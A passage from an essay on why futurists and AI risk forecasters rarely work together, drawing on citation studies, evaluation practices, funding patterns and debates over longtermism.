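*What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, is a well-known case for longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the interests of future generations, including very distant ones. The futurist Andy Hines found useful ideas in the book but was disappointed that MacAskill never mentioned the foresight field. Futurists had been explaining for 75 years why people should pay more attention to the future, and Hines thought most of them would find MacAskill's attempt "lengthy and amateurish". He skimmed other reviews and found none that objected to the omission.

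One book, especially one about ethics, is weak evidence, and citations give a broader picture. In *A Movement Matured*, Dayé (2023) analysed the references in 500 papers on futures studies from 2010 to 2022 and found 37 works with at least ten citations. Wendell Bell's *Foundations of Futures Studies* came first with 98, and the list also includes Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (15) and Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* (12). Futurists therefore cite popular books about superhuman machines and rare disasters, but the list includes nothing by Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord or Philip Tetlock. The newest work on it dates from 2015, so Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) was probably too recent to qualify, but Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* had been in print since 2005.

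In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) collected 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk and grouped them by the references they share. The ten clusters include AI, climate change, pandemics and governance, but not futures studies or foresight. *Futures* was among the most common journals only in the cluster of general texts that define and classify the risks. Researchers in the AI cluster published in *AI & Society* instead. Futures scholars and existential risk researchers thus share a journal for debates about what an existential catastrophe is, but have much less in common on AI. The search would have missed futures papers on AI that never use the phrase "existential risk", probably including some of the causal layered analyses.

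The two groups do have some contact. In 2020 *Futures* published a review by Beard, Rowe and Fox of methods for estimating the likelihood of existential hazards, and in 2019 *Foresight* published a paper by Seth Baum and colleagues on the long-term trajectories of human civilisation. Bruce Tonn, who has written on how to estimate existential risk, also helped the Association of Professional Futurists (APF) survey its members about evaluation. The Odyssean Institute, which helped create the Horizon Summit, has worked on both nuclear war and AI regulation.

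Shahar Avin's survey of ways to explore AI futures shows how partial this contact can be. Avin, an existential risk researcher, was looking for the kind of methods that futurists use. He discussed scenario planning, wargaming and role-play, but not causal layered analysis, the three horizons framework or backcasting, which are all standard in futures studies. He warned that his examples reflected his own region and discipline. He also knew of no participatory workshops on long-term AI. He thought such workshops could give policy advice more legitimacy, but that organisers would struggle to get experts to commit their time and would have to spend a lot on teaching everyone else.

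Futurists have since run workshops on AI, including in Hungary, but mostly without AI risk specialists. The two groups appear to read a little of each other's work but rarely collaborate on AI.

### Questions and time horizons

Futurists mostly ask what could happen or what people want, and forecasters ask what will happen. This difference isn't the main reason they rarely work together, because they often don't cooperate even when their questions overlap. The Kilian study, the Centre for Future Generations and the AI Futures Project all used futures methods to explore what could happen with AI, but they relied mainly on intelligence researchers, policy staff and forecasters, and involved few futurists.

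*A practical guide to long-term planning*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had spent two years advising government officials, describes "two distinct camps", longtermist theorists and long-term practitioners. Practitioners usually plan in stages. The British government, for example, has a target of net zero emissions by 2050, intermediate carbon budgets set 5 to 15 years ahead, and policies designed to meet each budget. The author found that longtermist research included forecasting but had few agreed goals, staged plans or scenarios for the next hundred years.

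A commenter replied that longtermists use concern for the future mainly to choose which problems to work on, while planners try to make progress on problems they already have. People can similarly use cost-effectiveness to choose a charity or to run one. This distinction explains a lot about longtermist philosophers but much less about AI risk analysts, who have already chosen their problem and now need a plan. The author also thought that planners' tools, such as vulnerability assessments, would help people choose among causes.

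Differing time horizons seem at first to be a barrier. In *What We Owe the Future, a Million-Year View*, a favourable review of MacAskill's book for the APF, Makelainen says that futurists usually look 10 to 20 years ahead and only occasionally 50 or 100. According to the planning guide, organisations rarely set targets more than about 30 years ahead. Futurists might reasonably feel that a million-year view is irrelevant to their work.

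But if different time horizons kept the two fields apart, they should cooperate on AI, where their horizons overlap. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects AGI by 2050 if it arrives at all, and the "race" story in AI 2027 ends in 2030. The Hungarian backcasters looked ahead to 2060, further than many AI forecasters do. Time horizons may separate futurists from longtermist philosophy, but they can't explain the separation from AI forecasting. Even a longtermist has to act soon, as the planning guide points out, because a billion-year plan would be practically indistinguishable from a thousand-year one.

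### Standards of proof

Futurists' guides to evaluation use a different standard from forecasters, who want to know how often a method gives the right answer. In *Applying Evaluation Thinking and Practice to Foresight*, Gardner, Barela and Bontoux (2024) suggest that evaluators of a visioning exercise examine whether the process was robust and inclusive and whether participants stayed committed to the vision. For scenarios that support a strategy, they suggest checking how far the strategy allows for alternative developments. They recommend approaches such as case studies, interviews and before-and-after assessments. Forecasting accuracy isn't one of the criteria in their framework.

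Most futurists don't apply even these criteria. Gardner, Abdullah and colleagues (2022) write in *APF Foresight Evaluation Task Force Report* that formal evaluation of foresight is "rarely done". They estimated that 30% of APF members evaluated their work in 2021, and hoped to raise the share to 75% within three to five years. Their survey drew 117 replies from about 500 members, and people interested in evaluation were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be lower. About a third of the difficulties members reported concerned resources, such as staff time and money, and another 10% concerned clients who weren't interested in the longer-term results. In 1981, forty years before the survey, Roy Amara had called for criteria to tell good futures work from bad.

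A forecaster who asks futurists for evidence will usually find that nobody has collected any, so it is too generous to futurists to blame the lack of collaboration on different standards of evidence.

Some futures scholars make a similar criticism of the field's use of theory. Fergnani and Chermack (2021), in *The resistance to scientific theory in futures and foresight*, argue that the field has failed to join the established social sciences because its own norms and beliefs are "self-sabotaging". They want theories about how foresight works inside organisations. Such a theory might explain why comparing several scenarios should help managers notice a change sooner, and when it would not. Researchers could then test it, with each test improving on the last. *Theory of and within foresight*, by scholars who review papers for futures journals and conferences, also describes the field's link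 to theory as relatively weak.

The journal published replies from ten experts. Minkkinen (2021), in *Rigor and diversity in the futures field*, welcomed the call for more rigour but raised questions about diversity. Hodgkinson (2021), in *Why appealing to the virtues of scientific theory (and method) is necessary*, agreed that theory matters but thought appeals to it would not be enough to change the field. The reply with the most hostile title is Cairns (2021), *Resistance to hegemony in theorising scenario methods*, described in its subtitle as a "manifesto". So some futurists want the kind of evidence forecasters ask for, while others see the demand as an attempt to impose one way of thinking.

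Futurists also have a good reply to forecasters. Gardner, Barela and Bontoux accept that long horizons and intangible results make foresight hard to evaluate, but point out that evaluators of political campaigns faced similar problems and spent two decades developing methods to address them. AI forecasters also have a problem with long horizons, as the 2022 tournament showed. On existential risk, they too must ask people to trust their work because of the process behind it.

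### Philosophical roots

The philosophies behind the two fields look incompatible, but this is probably not the main obstacle to working together, because futures studies includes methods from both traditions and has not divided over them. Scored forecasting assumes that there will be one outcome and that some people are better than others at judging how likely it is. Inayatullah's causal layered analysis, a futures studies method, draws on poststructuralism and treats the forecaster's categories as open to question. But the standard Delphi survey, also used in futures studies, has its roots in positivism, as Dayé notes. Positivism takes the natural sciences as the model for all knowledge.

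Dayé found no such division. The 37 most-cited works fall into four clusters, covering the field's political programme, its theory of knowledge, its methods in general, and scenarios, and authors regularly cite works from several clusters together. The most-cited author, Bell, argued that futures studies can count as a science because all science rests on conjecture. Futurists who can cite both Inayatullah and Herman Kahn should be able to cite Tetlock. Dayé cautions that citing a work does not imply agreement with it, so futurists may disagree more than their references suggest. It is still puzzling that they seldom cite forecasting research, even to disagree with it.

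Political differences may separate the two groups more than philosophical ones do. Dayé thinks futures studies has remained partly a social movement because its central ideas are unavoidably political, and many of its most-cited works call for a transformation of society. Forecasters who aim for well-calibrated probabilities may be wary of joining a movement, and many futurists may see AI forecasting as part of the technology industry they want to change.

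### Money and venues

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Professional futurists earn much of their income from companies and governments, which mostly want to know about their own markets and policies over the next decade or two. If money explains why futurists and AI forecasters rarely work together, they should do so more often when a funder of AI safety pays futurists.

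This has happened at least once, when the Future of Life Institute helped pay for the Millennium Project's study of AGI governance. Leading AI researchers later joined the expert panel that grew out of it. One case can't prove much, especially since the Millennium Project was already interested in AGI, but it fits this explanation better than the others. The futurists used their usual methods and standards of proof, and people worried about AI catastrophe still found their work useful.

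Funders may also have discouraged the practical work that would bring the groups together. *A practical guide to long-term planning* reported in 2021 that most longtermist funders were extremely reluctant to pay for policy work, and that researchers had dismissed proposals for practical research as intractable. Senior staff reportedly advised an academic at a longtermist organisation against studying how existing institutions plan for the long term. These are one person's reports, some second-hand, and the guide acknowledges that useful work might be going on in private.

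The groups also publish in different places, so they can easily miss relevant work. AI forecasters mostly use online forums, institute websites and preprints, while futures scholars write for their own journals. The Hungarian researchers searched leading journals for earlier backcasting on AI, but Convergence Analysis published its review of "theories of victory" on its own website.

Existential risk research is hard to enter, too. Jehn and colleagues found that many of its most prolific authors worked at a few institutions, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which closed in 2024. They recommend new conferences, perhaps new journals, and closer links with neighbouring subjects such as systemic risk and policy, but they don't mention futures studies.

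### Doubts about existential risk

Futures scholars disagree about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so scepticism alone does not explain why they rarely work with people who study that risk. Some, such as Dufva and Slotte Dufva, play it down, and *Techistentialism* (2024), an essay on the Association of Professional Futurists' website, asks whether "superstupidity" could be as dangerous as superintelligence. Others take the danger seriously. Makelainen agrees with MacAskill that an AGI could lock in present-day values, including mistakes that nobody has yet recognised, and calls for institutions to prevent it.

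Makelainen's main disagreement with MacAskill even suggests a higher risk. MacAskill argues that if 99% of people died, most knowledge would survive in people's minds, libraries and digital storage. Makelainen replies that much of the most important knowledge is practical skill that nobody has written down, and that modern industry depends on a few specialists and places. For example, two mines in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply the very pure quartz used to make computer chips. If Makelainen is right, some disasters that people would survive might still do permanent damage, which would make them existential. AI risk analysts could use this kind of criticism.

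Much of the hostility concerns longtermism more than AI. *Treacherous Utopia*, an article in the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' magazine FARSIGHT, describes a dispute between Émile Torres and Anders Sandberg. Torres, a philosopher who once worked with several existential risk institutes, argues that people who expect trillions of future lives could justify almost anything to protect them, including violence. Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, says he has never met a longtermist who condones violence and accuses critics of attacking the most extreme version of longtermism. He wants people to spread their efforts across different moral views in case one is wrong.

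Torres's argument is a reason to be careful about longtermists' proposals, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Concern about AI also doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Even the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk could justify expensive precautions for the sake of people alive today, so a futurist who rejects longtermism entirely still has a strong reason to study the danger.

### Narrow panels and reinvented methods

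Futurists who value broad participation have good grounds to criticise AI forecasting. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended effective altruism meetups. Jehn and colleagues found that about 75% of authors in existential risk research were men, that the ten most prolific included no women, and that authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of publications. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked in the field, argued that it relied on a moral outlook that did not represent most of humanity.

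Forecasters can answer that a probability doesn't become more accurate because more kinds of people agree with it. They can also point to the tournament's survey of the public, whose answers depended heavily on how the organisers asked. These are good replies when the question is how likely something is, but they don't apply when a group is deciding which future to aim for or needs to hear about harms its members would never experience.

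Futurists don't always meet their own standard either, as the narrow panels in Hungary and Washington showed. The literature is more varied than the workshops, since Dayé found that authors from outside the West are prominent among the field's most-cited writers.

Longtermists and AI safety researchers have been criticized for rebuilding tools that already exist. Hines made this criticism of MacAskill's arguments, and the planning guide makes it of methods. Longtermist philosophers, for example, worry about "cluelessness", meaning that nobody can know the long-term effects of an action. According to the guide, this is essentially the same problem as deep uncertainty, for which planners already had robust decision making and adaptive plans. Mogensen and Thorstad have since taken up the subject, and they note that philosophers had paid little attention to robust satisficing despite its popularity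 with practitioners.

The guide partly defends the researchers it criticises, on the grounds that academic work is slower than policy work, the longtermist community was young, and practitioners may themselves use forecasting too little. Reinventing a method can also improve it, as the Centre for Future Generations did with its precise yes-or-no questions.

Futurists neglect existing tools too. For example, the European Policy Delphi used ratings that are hard to score. Outsiders criticise futurists for neglecting probability more widely. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* warns policymakers about using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI, and describes the move away from probabilistic thinking as a common tactic. Its summary acknowledges that probabilistic thinking also has weaknesses. Futurists can reply that a numerical probability may be falsely precise under deep uncertainty,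 but they could still score forecasts on questions that will have answers within a year or two.

Hines suggested inviting longtermists to a futures meeting to look for common ground. A joint experiment would give both sides a better reason to come. The APF's task force hoped that researchers would one day compare organisations that had used foresight with organisations that had not, across several countries. Forecasters, who have experience of randomised trials, could help improve on that design, and futurists could supply the workshops and participants.
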